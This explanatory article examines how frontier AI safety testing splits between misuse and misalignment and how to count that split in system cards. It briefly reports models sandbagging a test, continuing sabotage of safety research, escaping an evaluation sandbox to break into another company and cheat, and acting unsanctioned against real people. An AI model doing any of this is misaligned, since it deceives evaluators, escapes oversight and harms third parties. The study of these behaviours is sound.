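# How Frontier AI Testing Divides Between Misuse and Misalignment: What the Counts Show

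## What does it mean to divide testing between misuse and misalignment?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. They write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, using tools to pursue a goal through long tasks with little supervision. Because the same skills could do serious damage, several kinds of organisation test the models for danger. Developers test their own models, usually before release. Some governments run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after launch. Independent evaluators, which are separate from both developers and government, also test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as typically non-profits that specialise in one type of evaluation, and locates all the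 main ones in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among them, METR is known for testing how well models work alone, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive.

Most of what the public learns about this work comes from system cards (also called model cards), the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Zhang (2026), in a master's capstone titled *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also calls them the main vehicle for disclosure and notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now require transparency from developers. Institutes and evaluators publish results on their own websites, and some of these also appear in developers' system cards. The choice of tests often follows from a developer's safety framework, a published policy that lists the risks the developer tests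 for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Zhang reports that nearly all of these frameworks set such levels for cyberattacks and for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

### Two sources of harm

Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer and operator did not intend, whatever the user wanted. Either can occur without the other, as Carter Musheno explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For example, a model may assist an attacker exactly as asked, or break its rules while trying to help an honest user.

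Misalignment is the looser of the two terms. In its primer, CSIS describes a range that begins with ordinary error, such as a model misreading the context of a question. The middle of the range covers models that exploit a loophole or conceal information because doing so serves an objective. The far end would be a lasting aim incompatible with human control, which CSIS says no study has demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. Much of the evidence for the middle of the range comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately made a model's goal conflict with its instructions.

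Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where an AI system actively undermines it, so in principle people could lose control without any misaligned model. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers must act without a shared, workable understanding of what "loss of control" means, even though the term already appears in legislation and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

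The broad split is still conventional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. It also covers risks that fit neither heading, such as effects on the labour market. Under the EU code, developers must always assess CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Manipulation is hard to classify because it could come from a propagandist using the model or from the model itself.

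Misuse and misalignment also differ in when they can cause harm. A malicious outsider needs access to the model, so a developer that tests for misuse shortly before release has tested in time. A misaligned model can do harm without an outsider, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable one would already do so during training or internal tests.

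### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A second division, between capability and propensity, cuts across the one between misuse and misalignment. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses the EU code's definitions, in which a capability is what a model can do and a propensity is what it is likely to do in a given situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues with separating tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of the tendency to use them harmfully. It adds that proving a model has an ability reveals little about when the model will use it.

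A virology troubleshooting exam is a typical misuse capability test, which measures whether a model could help a person cause serious harm. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang describes, PhD-level virologists wrote 322 questions based on scenarios. In a troubleshooting question, the model must work out why an experiment went wrong. This skill matters because written instructions are seldom enough in a laboratory. A novice lacks the practical knowledge that experts pick up at the bench, and a model that could supply it would remove one obstacle to making a weapon. Developers compare the model's score with those of human experts and other models. Some also test a version without safety training, because they want to know the most the model can do and safety training would make it refuse some of the questions.

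The exam measures only one part of the path to harm, so researchers need further arguments to show that a high-scoring model could help someone make a weapon. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work itself, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the several stages.

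A propensity test has to work differently, because there is no right answer for the model to find. Researchers built 297 scenarios for the AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026). In each one, a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios vary in the motive for the research, its method, and whether the work would threaten the model's continued operation. Nobody instructs the model to sabotage anything. It carries out its task alone, and then other language models, followed by human reviewers, search the transcript for signs of sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same programme.

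The institute tested four Claude models and found no spontaneous sabotage in any of them. In a harder version, the researchers gave each model a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports, from the institute's results in that card, that the newer Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

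Such a test measures how often a model behaves a certain way under particular conditions, and the result depends heavily on those conditions. All four models in the April study could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when researchers prompted them to. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the institute warns against reading too much into the absence of sabotage.

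Capability tests have a related problem, since a score reflects a model's ability only if the model tried. CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note stating that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. The model reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses it as one obstacle to sound evaluation. If sandbagging became common, evaluators could not trust a misuse test until they had determined whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which is a question about misalignment.

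### Where autonomy tests belong

Autonomy tests measure whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, copy itself or automate AI research. They work much like the virology exam. Evaluators set a task with a definite goal, provide tools and score the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that, for the models of mid-2025, Google used a published set of research engineering tasks, and OpenAI's tests included its own interview questions for research engineers.

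These tests, however, are motivated mainly by concern about losing control of AI, not about malicious users. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, puts the ability to do AI research under loss of control. A model reaches the draft's threshold if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles the pace of researchers' work. Past that point, according to the draft, AI progress might speed itself up and become too fast for the people and rules meant to oversee it.

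The Singapore Consensus treats both ability and tendency as necessary parts of assessing loss of control. An assessment has to establish whether a model could undermine the measures that keep it in check, and also how often and why it uses such abilities against its developers' wishes. A model that cannot hide its actions or copy itself poses little threat of this kind whatever its tendencies, and a model that can do these things may never do them. The autonomy test therefore supplies the ability half of an argument about misalignment, though it is built like a test for misuse. Someone who sorts tests by method will group it with the virology exam, while someone who sorts them by the danger they address will group it with the sabotage scenarios. How much that choice changes the totals depends on the coding rule, the written rule for assigning each page or test to a category.

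Other tests also fall between misuse and misalignment. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a section on deceptive alignment, with five tests of whether the model could get around oversight and seven of how well it could reason about itself and its surroundings. The Future of Life Institute notes that these tests cover capabilities but not propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025) does measure propensities, but mostly in fields that people associate with misuse, such as biological and chemical security. It also covers self-proliferation.

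A single cyber test can produce evidence about both misuse and misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation measured hacking ability, as intended, but it also exposed conduct that nobody had asked for. The same month the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters off took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A tally that counts each test once, by its purpose, would put all of these under misuse.

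### Effort, coverage, depth and output

Even when people agree on the categories, "how much testing goes to each?" can refer to effort, coverage, depth or output. Effort is the staff time, money and computing that an organisation spends. Coverage is whether a risk gets tested at all, depth is how thoroughly testers examine it, and output is what they publish. The split between misuse and misalignment can differ across these measures, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

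Most people who ask how testing is divided have effort in mind, but outsiders can see almost nothing of how effort is split by risk. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It lists cyber misuse, alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, but does not say what each receives. IFP, a US think tank, has estimated what the work of CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, would cost, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP breaks its estimate down by task, so it does not show how much would go to biology and how much to loss of control.

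Coverage is easier to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, records which risks each framework names and omits. For example, the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, addresses loss of control and biological and chemical misuse but omits nuclear risks and AI research. But a "yes" in a table of risks may represent months of work or very little. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta stated in its Llama 4 report that it had tested for CBRN risks, but gave no details of the tests and no numerical results.

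Tests that a summary counts as one evaluation of one risk can differ greatly in depth. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes several tiers of testing. The lightest consisted of automated tests that the institute could run within a few days. The most intensive took several weeks and used outside experts to probe the model, sometimes along with trials involving human participants. Depth also varies within a single report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI gave its model twelve attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a success if any attempt worked, but often allowed only one attempt on tests of self-improvement. Giving a model more attempts brings the result closer to the limit of its ability.

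Of the four, only output is routinely visible across organisations. Anyone can count pages, named tests, blog posts and papers. Each count is a proxy for effort that outsiders can't observe, and every figure for the division between misuse and misalignment rests on such proxies. They may be biased in one direction. For instance, if testers withhold biological findings because the details are hazardous, the counts could understate misuse testing.

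### The counts that exist

No published study appears to measure the whole division across developers, institutes and independent evaluators. The closest is a listing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Its July 2025 edition covers the reports of seven companies and gives the named tests and page ranges in each for biology and chemistry, cyber offence, AI research, and scheming and misalignment. The listing is careful, but it covers only developers' reports, so it includes outside testers only where a developer mentions them. It also does not calculate the shares of testing devoted to misuse and misalignment.

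Prandi and colleagues computed shares for six public benchmarks. Using a language model that they checked against human judgments, they sorted 194,955 questions by the capabilities and propensities in the EU code. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This absence is due in large part to the choice of benchmarks. Nearly nine-tenths of the questions come from two benchmarks, a general-knowledge exam and a test of social bias, and the six include none of the specialised tests reported in the risk sections of system cards. The study is good evidence about popular public benchmarks but weak evidence about frontier safety testing.

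Other reviews are even narrower. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how fully developers report one family of misuse tests and does not cover misalignment tests. The review of safety frameworks looks at policies, which state what a company intends to test. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system cards with those of OpenAI and Google to see how far outsiders could verify them, so it assessed the quality of the reporting rather than its subject. Working out the overall division between misuse and misalignment testing requires combining counts made in different units and under different rules.

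## How is the division counted, and how far do the counter's choices move it?

Anyone who counts how testing divides between misuse and misalignment has to choose which documents to read, what unit to count, which categories to use, where to put an item that fits two categories, and what total to divide by. A reader can count a system card from its table of contents in a few minutes, but two people can read the same card accurately and arrive at shares more than 20 percentage points apart because they made these choices differently.

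### Documents and units

A count might cover one system card, all of a developer's cards, or the publications of a whole field. Developers correct their reports, release several sizes of a model at once, and describe the same test in a card, a blog post and a paper, so the counter needs rules for duplicates. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, wrote such rules for a review of how developers and outsiders report on topics such as bias, privacy and energy use. They counted models released together as one release, and an updated version as a new release if it had its own release materials. They merged a web page, a paper and a leaderboard that presented the same experiments, and used the latest version of each document. They warn that they may have missed some duplicates because reports described experiments too vaguely, which would inflate the counts.

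Double counting is a particular risk when a count covers both developers and outside testers. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has about two pages on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Someone who counts both Anthropic's pages and the institute's own publications may include the same work twice.

The usual units are the page, the named test, the task and the publication. Pages are easy to count and easy for someone else to check, but length depends on the writing as well as the testing. Charts take up space, and a new method needs more explanation than one the developer has described before. Named tests avoid that problem, but it can be unclear what counts as one test. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 card lists four evaluations of the model's ability to do AI research, but one is a suite of six tasks, so a counter could record four tests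 or nine. For biology, the card's summary tables list five evaluations and its results section reports six, because the tables omit a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. If the unit is the publication, a short blog post counts as much as a 150-page report.

### Categories

A counter can take the categories from a developer's chapter headings, invent them, or borrow a published scheme. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains one such scheme, which many developers already have reason to use. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's part on the most advanced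 models, defines the four "specified systemic risks" that developers must always assess.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Place in a two-way split |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors | Misuse, though accidents fit poorly |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities | Misuse |
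| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment, with autonomy added |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Either |

The code's definition of loss of control lists self-replication, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as possible sources, alongside misalignment, deception and power-seeking. A counter who follows the code therefore puts autonomy tests, such as a test of AI research ability, in the same category as tests for deception.

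An appendix to the same chapter of the code uses a different scheme, listing 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as potential sources of risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, offensive cyber skills and CBRN skills. The propensities include harmful resistance to having one's goals changed, hallucination and discriminatory bias. Prandi and colleagues used these lists in their study of public benchmarks. This scheme groups a test of whether a model could sabotage its developer with the virology exam, and a test of whether it makes up facts with the sabotage scenarios.

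METR's template for a safety framework divides loss of control more finely. It sets one level for AI research and another for sabotage, which covers abilities such as undermining safety research, defeating monitoring or making a successor model misaligned. METR separates the two because the abilities needed for sabotage may differ from those needed to automate research. Fine categories are also more practical for counting, because a reader can add them together but can't separate pages that the counter has already merged.

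### The formula

Once the counter has sorted the units, the share is a simple fraction:

misalignment share = 100 × A ÷ (A + M)

Here A is the number of units assigned to misalignment and M the number assigned to misuse. Some counters instead divide by T, the total length of the document, to get 100 × A ÷ T. A ÷ (A + M) measures how testing divides between the two dangers, whereas A ÷ T measures how prominent misalignment is in the whole document and changes whenever the developer adds or removes unrelated material. For example, Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a chapter of general capability results that the Sonnet 4.5 card lacks, which lowers A ÷ T even if the safety testing is identical.

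The formula also shows that, page for page, disputes about which side an item belongs on affect the share more than disputes about whether to include it. Moving k pages from misuse to misalignment leaves the denominator unchanged and raises the share by 100 × k ÷ (A + M) percentage points. Adding k pages that were previously outside the count increases the denominator, so the share moves by less.

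### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a 147-page system card. A commenter on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card listed the length of each section and noted that the alignment section was by far the longest.

| Section of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment assessment | 65 |
| Safety-framework evaluations | 25 |
| Cyber capabilities | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 |
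| Model welfare assessment | 9 |
| Agentic safety | 7 |
| Introduction | 5 |
| Honesty | 5 |
| Abstract and contents | 4 |
| Reward hacking | 4 |
| Total | 147 |

The lengths match the card's table of contents. The reader calculated that alignment takes up 44% of the document. Another commenter gave the card's length as 149 pages, which would lower the share by only about half a point.

To divide this between misuse and misalignment, the counter has to decide which sections test for each. The simplest rule counts the alignment chapter as misalignment and the cyber and safety-framework chapters as misuse. That leaves out 43 pages, including four sections that arguably belong in the count. The safeguards chapter measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. The agentic safety chapter covers malicious use of the model as a coding agent, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides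 instructions in material the model reads. The honesty chapter tests, among other things, how the model handles obscure questions and questions with a false premise. The fourth section covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well on a task without doing it as intended.

| Rule | Misalignment pages | Pages counted | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment chapter as a share of the whole card | 65 | 147 | 44.2% |
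| Alignment against cyber and framework evaluations | 65 | 104 | 62.5% |
| The 104 pages, with safeguards and agentic safety added to misuse | 65 | 120 | 54.2% |
| The 104 pages, with honesty and reward hacking added to misalignment | 74 | 113 | 65.5% |
| The 104 pages, with all four chapters added | 74 | 129 | 57.4% |

Each of these additions is defensible but open to objection. A refusal test concerns misuse, but it measures how the model responds to requests for harmful help rather than its capability to provide it. The safeguards chapter also includes about four pages on political and social bias, which have little to do with misuse in the sense used here. About five of the seven agentic safety pages deal with prompt injection, where the attacker is often targeting the user. If the counter adds only the remaining seven pages or so from these two chapters, the misalignment share is 58.6%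 instead of 54.2%. Reward hacking fits the misalignment category better than honesty does, because it involves a model pursuing something other than what its developer intended, while a wrong answer to an obscure question may be an ordinary mistake. Adding reward hacking alone makes the share 63.9%.

The alignment chapter is also mixed. About two of its pages cover whether the model cooperates with misuse, and counting them as misuse lowers the misalignment share from 62.5% to 60.6%. Another five pages cover the model's ability to commit sabotage. Someone sorting tests by capability and propensity would group these with the cyber tests.

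The largest block in the chapter is 26 pages of interpretability research, in which Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings. If a counter leaves these pages out and compares only tests of outward behaviour, misalignment and misuse have 39 pages each, a 50% share. That rule is hard to fully justify, because part of the research was a behavioural test: the researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation and observed how it then acted. Still, Anthropic says this was the first time it had used methods from this field in a system card, and this new work takes up more pages than the entire chapter of framework evaluations.

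The misuse side was probably shorter than it would have been for a more important release. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors, so its safety framework did not require a comprehensive assessment. For CBRN, Anthropic relied on automated tests and left out two methods that take more work: trials that compare people working with and without the model, and red teaming, in which outside experts try to get dangerous help from it. It also referred readers to the earlier Claude 4 card for details. A page count of this card therefore reflects the kind of release as well as Anthropic's priorities.

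### Moving the autonomy pages

All of these calculations count the 25 pages of safety-framework evaluations as misuse, but nearly half of those pages concern autonomy. According to the table of contents, one page describes the process, 11 cover CBRN, 12 cover autonomous AI research, and the last covers cyber and a closing statement. The CBRN and AI research sections share a page, where a chart of biology results appears above the start of the AI research section. The usual convention is to count a shared page toward the section that begins on it.

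Anthropic's explanation of the AI research tests supports more than one way of coding them. One concern, also found in METR's template, is that AI could advance faster than efforts to manage its risks. Anthropic also sees the ability to do AI research as an early sign of high autonomy, which could amplify "both misalignment and misuse risks". But once a model can replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the framework requires the company to identify the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them. The framework has no matching requirement about malicious users at that level.

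Starting from the simple rule, with 104 pages in the count, the treatment of these 12 pages changes the result as follows.

| Treatment of the 12 autonomy pages | Misalignment | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to misuse | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
| All to misalignment | 74.0% | 26.0% | – |
| Half to each | 68.3% | 31.7% | – |
| Counted in full on both sides | 74.0% | 37.5% | – |
| Separate category | 62.5% | 26.0% | 11.5% |
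| Left out of the count | 70.7% | 29.3% | – |

Moving the pages from one side to the other shifts the share by 11.5 points, more than any of the additions in the previous table. Counting them on both sides makes the shares sum to 111.5%, which is legitimate as long as the counter discloses the double counting. Nothing in the pages supports splitting them in half, since nobody has shown that half the purpose of these tests is to prevent misuse. A separate category gives readers the most information, because they can calculate the other rows from it.

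Combining choices widens the range of results. If autonomy, honesty and reward hacking all count as misalignment, and safeguards and agentic safety are left out, misalignment's share of the pages is 76.1%. If autonomy stays under misuse, and safeguards and agentic safety are added there, the share is 54.2%. Both counts keep the alignment chapter whole, and both put misalignment above half, so a misalignment majority is a reasonably firm result for this card, but its size depends on the coding rule.

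Sorting the same card by the code's four risks gives yet another division. Loss of control gets 77 pages if it includes the whole alignment chapter and the autonomy tests. Cyber offence gets 15 pages and CBRN gets 11. Harmful manipulation has no chapter, although the safeguards chapter reports how the model handled requests to help with influence operations. The remaining 44 pages, or 30% of the card, are in chapters whose headings don't clearly match any of the four risks.

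Coding rules written for one system card can also fail on the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a judgment about alignment risk in its summary of the framework evaluations, so a counter who kept coding every framework page as misuse or autonomy would miscode that judgment.

### Whether two coders agree

A written rule is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. To find out, researchers have two coders sort the same items separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

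κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The following figures are invented. Two coders have each sorted the same 100 pages.

| Invented example | B: misuse | B: misalignment | Total |
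|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| A: misalignment | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The coders agree on 30 + 50 = 80 of the 100 pages, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Coder A chose misuse for 42% of the pages and coder B for 38%, so by chance they would both choose misuse for 0.42 × 0.38, or about 16%, and both choose misalignment for 0.58 × 0.62, or about 36%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum of these, about 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the coders' agreement is a little more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

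The correction is especially important when one category dominates. Suppose each coder assigns 10 of the 100 pages to misuse, and they never choose the same ones. They agree on 80 pages even though they have no common understanding of what misuse is. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa and the share also measure different things. In the table, the coders disagree about 20 pages, but their misalignment shares are 58% and 62% because most of the disagreements cancel out. High agreement shows that a rule is clear, but not that it is right. Two coders who both count autonomy as misuse may have a kappa of 1, and so may two who both follow the opposite rule, but on the Sonnet 4.5 card the two pairs would report shares 11.5 points apart.

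Reuel and colleagues had 16 people annotate reports in varying pairs, scoring each topic on a scale instead of sorting it into categories. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows for changing pairs and counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Alpha was 0.75 for reports that developers issued with their models and 0.83 for material published afterwards. Across the 390 judgments made independently by two people, the scores matched exactly in 85.4% of cases and differed by more than one point in 3.8%. That is solid agreement for a task that requires judgment, though about one score in seven still depended on who assigned it.

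### Presence and detail

A yes/no count is quick, and coders seldom disagree about it, but it records only coverage. A graded scale also records how much detail a report gives. Reuel and colleagues gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics:

- 0 if it contained no evaluation of the topic
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for the problem
- 2 for concrete results without enough information about the method
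- 3 for enough detail that a reader could properly understand or reproduce the evaluation

A report could score a 1 on the scale adapted for financial and environmental costs if it gave technical details, such as the type of chip, from which an outsider might estimate the cost.

A yes/no count and an average score can rank topics in opposite orders. Of the 186 reports that developers issued at release, 86 included something about financial costs and 77 something about environmental costs. Environmental costs nevertheless had the higher average score, about 0.66 against 0.54, when the averages that Reuel and colleagues give for each type of organisation are weighted by its number of reports. Fewer reports covered environmental costs, but those that did tended to give more detail. Meta, for example, averaged 2.75 for environmental costs and 1.0 for financial costs.

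An average of this kind treats the step from no mention to a vague mention as equal to the step from bare results to a full account of the method. But the scores only rank reports, which is why Reuel and colleagues used a statistical model designed for ordered data when they tested what influenced the scores.

A yes/no count of the Sonnet 4.5 card would record that Anthropic covered CBRN, while the scale would score each part separately. Biology would score 2 or 3 on most tests, because Anthropic describes the tasks, thresholds and results. Nuclear and radiological risks would score 1, because Anthropic says that the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates its models for these risks but does not publish the findings. For chemical weapons, Anthropic says that it runs no specific evaluations of its own and relies on partners. A page count would partly capture these differences,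 because the chemical, nuclear and radiological passages together take up less than a page, but unlike the scale, it cannot distinguish a detailed page from a padded one.

The seven topics in this study are bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Sensitive content overlaps somewhat with misuse, but a split between misuse and misalignment leaves out most of the others. The study also leaves out work that such a split would include. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because those organisations evaluate risks, such as biosecurity, that were outside the study's scope.

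Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on two of these neglected topics, bias and environmental costs, declined over time. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. A count limited to misuse and misalignment would not show this decline, because a developer could remove every page on bias from its system cards without changing A ÷ (A + M).

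## How have Anthropic's system cards divided their pages since 2023?

Anthropic published its first full alignment assessment in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, so its 2023 and 2024 reports have no comparable chapter to count. In the September 2025 card for Sonnet 4.5, the assessment took up 65 of 147 pages. Over the following year, the number of alignment pages nearly doubled and then fell by more than half, while the combined total for biology, chemistry and cyber stayed between 20 and 30 pages.

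### Five cards under one rule

The counts below come from the cards' contents pages and use the same coding rule throughout:

- Chemical and biological pages are those in the section on these weapons in the safety-framework chapter. For Sonnet 4.5, this section also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.
- Cyber pages are those in the cyber chapter, plus one page on cyber in Sonnet 4.5's framework chapter.
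- Autonomy pages are those in the framework chapter's section on autonomy or AI research.
- Alignment pages are those in the alignment assessment and, in cards that have one, the "alignment risk update" in the framework chapter.

As before, a page shared between sections counts toward the section that begins on it. The count excludes introductions, the description of the risk assessment process, appendices, and the chapters on safeguards, agentic safety, model welfare and general capabilities.

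| Card | Total pages | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Autonomy and AI research | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 147 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 65 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 245 | 13 | 7 | 14 | 91 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 246 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 316 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 124 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 210 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 52 |

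The totals for 2026 count only up to the page where the last item in the contents begins, so they may be a few pages short. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a card because, according to Anthropic, they are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follow the same arrangement, with some changes.

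Page references to the Mythos Preview card can be off by one. An online wiki about the card gives its length as 244 pages (*Overview*) and places the model welfare chapter on pages 144 to 182 (*Section 5*). In Anthropic's current version, that chapter is on pages 145 to 183, apparently because Anthropic inserted a page of corrections the day after publication. The alignment chapter has moved from pages 53–143 to 54–144, and the framework chapter from 15–45 to 16–46. Their lengths, 91 and 31 pages, haven't changed.

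### Growth in pages and growth in share

The next table shows the counts as shares. The first three columns of figures compare alignment with misuse (the chemical, biological and cyber pages), with autonomy counted differently in each. The last column compares alignment with the whole card.

| Card | Misalignment share, autonomy left out | Autonomy counted as misuse | Autonomy counted as misalignment | Alignment as a share of the whole card |
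|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 63% | 75% | 44% |
| Mythos Preview | 82% | 73% | 84% | 37% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 70% | 82% | 32% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 82% | 73% | 83% | 39% |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 63% | 57% | 67% | 25% |

Between the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 system cards, the number of pages on alignment grew by 91%, from 65 to 124. The whole card grew by 115%, so alignment's share fell from 44% to 39%. Much of the additional length covered topics other than misuse and misalignment. For example, Mythos 5's card has a 56-page chapter on general capabilities, which Sonnet 4.5's card lacks, and its chapter on model welfare is 34 pages long, compared with nine for Sonnet 4.5.

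Over the same period, the misuse pages increased only from 26 to 28. Alignment's share of the two combined therefore rose from 71% to 82%, even though its share of the whole card fell.

The September 2026 card reversed most of these changes. The total fell by a third, and the alignment pages fell by 58%, to fewer than in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Misuse pages rose from 28 to 30. If they had stayed at 28, the misalignment share would have been 65% instead of 63%, so almost all of the drop in that share comes from the shorter alignment material.

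This pattern changes little if misuse is defined more broadly. Each card also has seven to nine pages, in other chapters or an appendix, on how often the model refuses harmful requests and how it responds to malicious users of its coding and computer-use tools. Counting those pages as misuse lowers alignment's share by four to six percentage points in every card and leaves Mythos 5.1 with the lowest share. Alignment still has more than half of the pages in all five cards, however autonomy is classified.

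### What fills the alignment pages

The alignment chapter contains quite different kinds of evidence. The table below breaks down the chapter in each 2026 card, excluding the separate risk updates.

| Part of the alignment chapter | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and summary | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Reports from use, and review of training | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
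| Automated behavioural audit | 12 | 17 | 21 | 18 |
| External testing | 3 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Targeted tests, including honesty | 15 | 21 | 29 | 5 |
| Model internals | 32 | 11 | 20 | 4 |
| Ability to evade safeguards, and reliability of the tests | 12 | 16 | 36 | 8 |
| Total | 91 | 73 | 119 | 49 |

In the automated behavioural audit, Anthropic tests a model in simulated situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and says it covers thousands of scenarios. The results include whether the model misleads users, refuses legitimate work or does something concerning on its own initiative. They also include whether it cooperates with human misuse, and the results on that take up about four pages of the Mythos 5 card. Counting those pages as misuse would lower the card's misalignment share from 82% to 79%.

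Each targeted test covers one behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether the model took destructive or reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, whether it followed its "constitution" (the document that describes how Claude should behave), and whether it refused to help with AI safety research. Tests of honesty and hallucination take up six of the 15 pages, though it is debatable whether they belong in the count.

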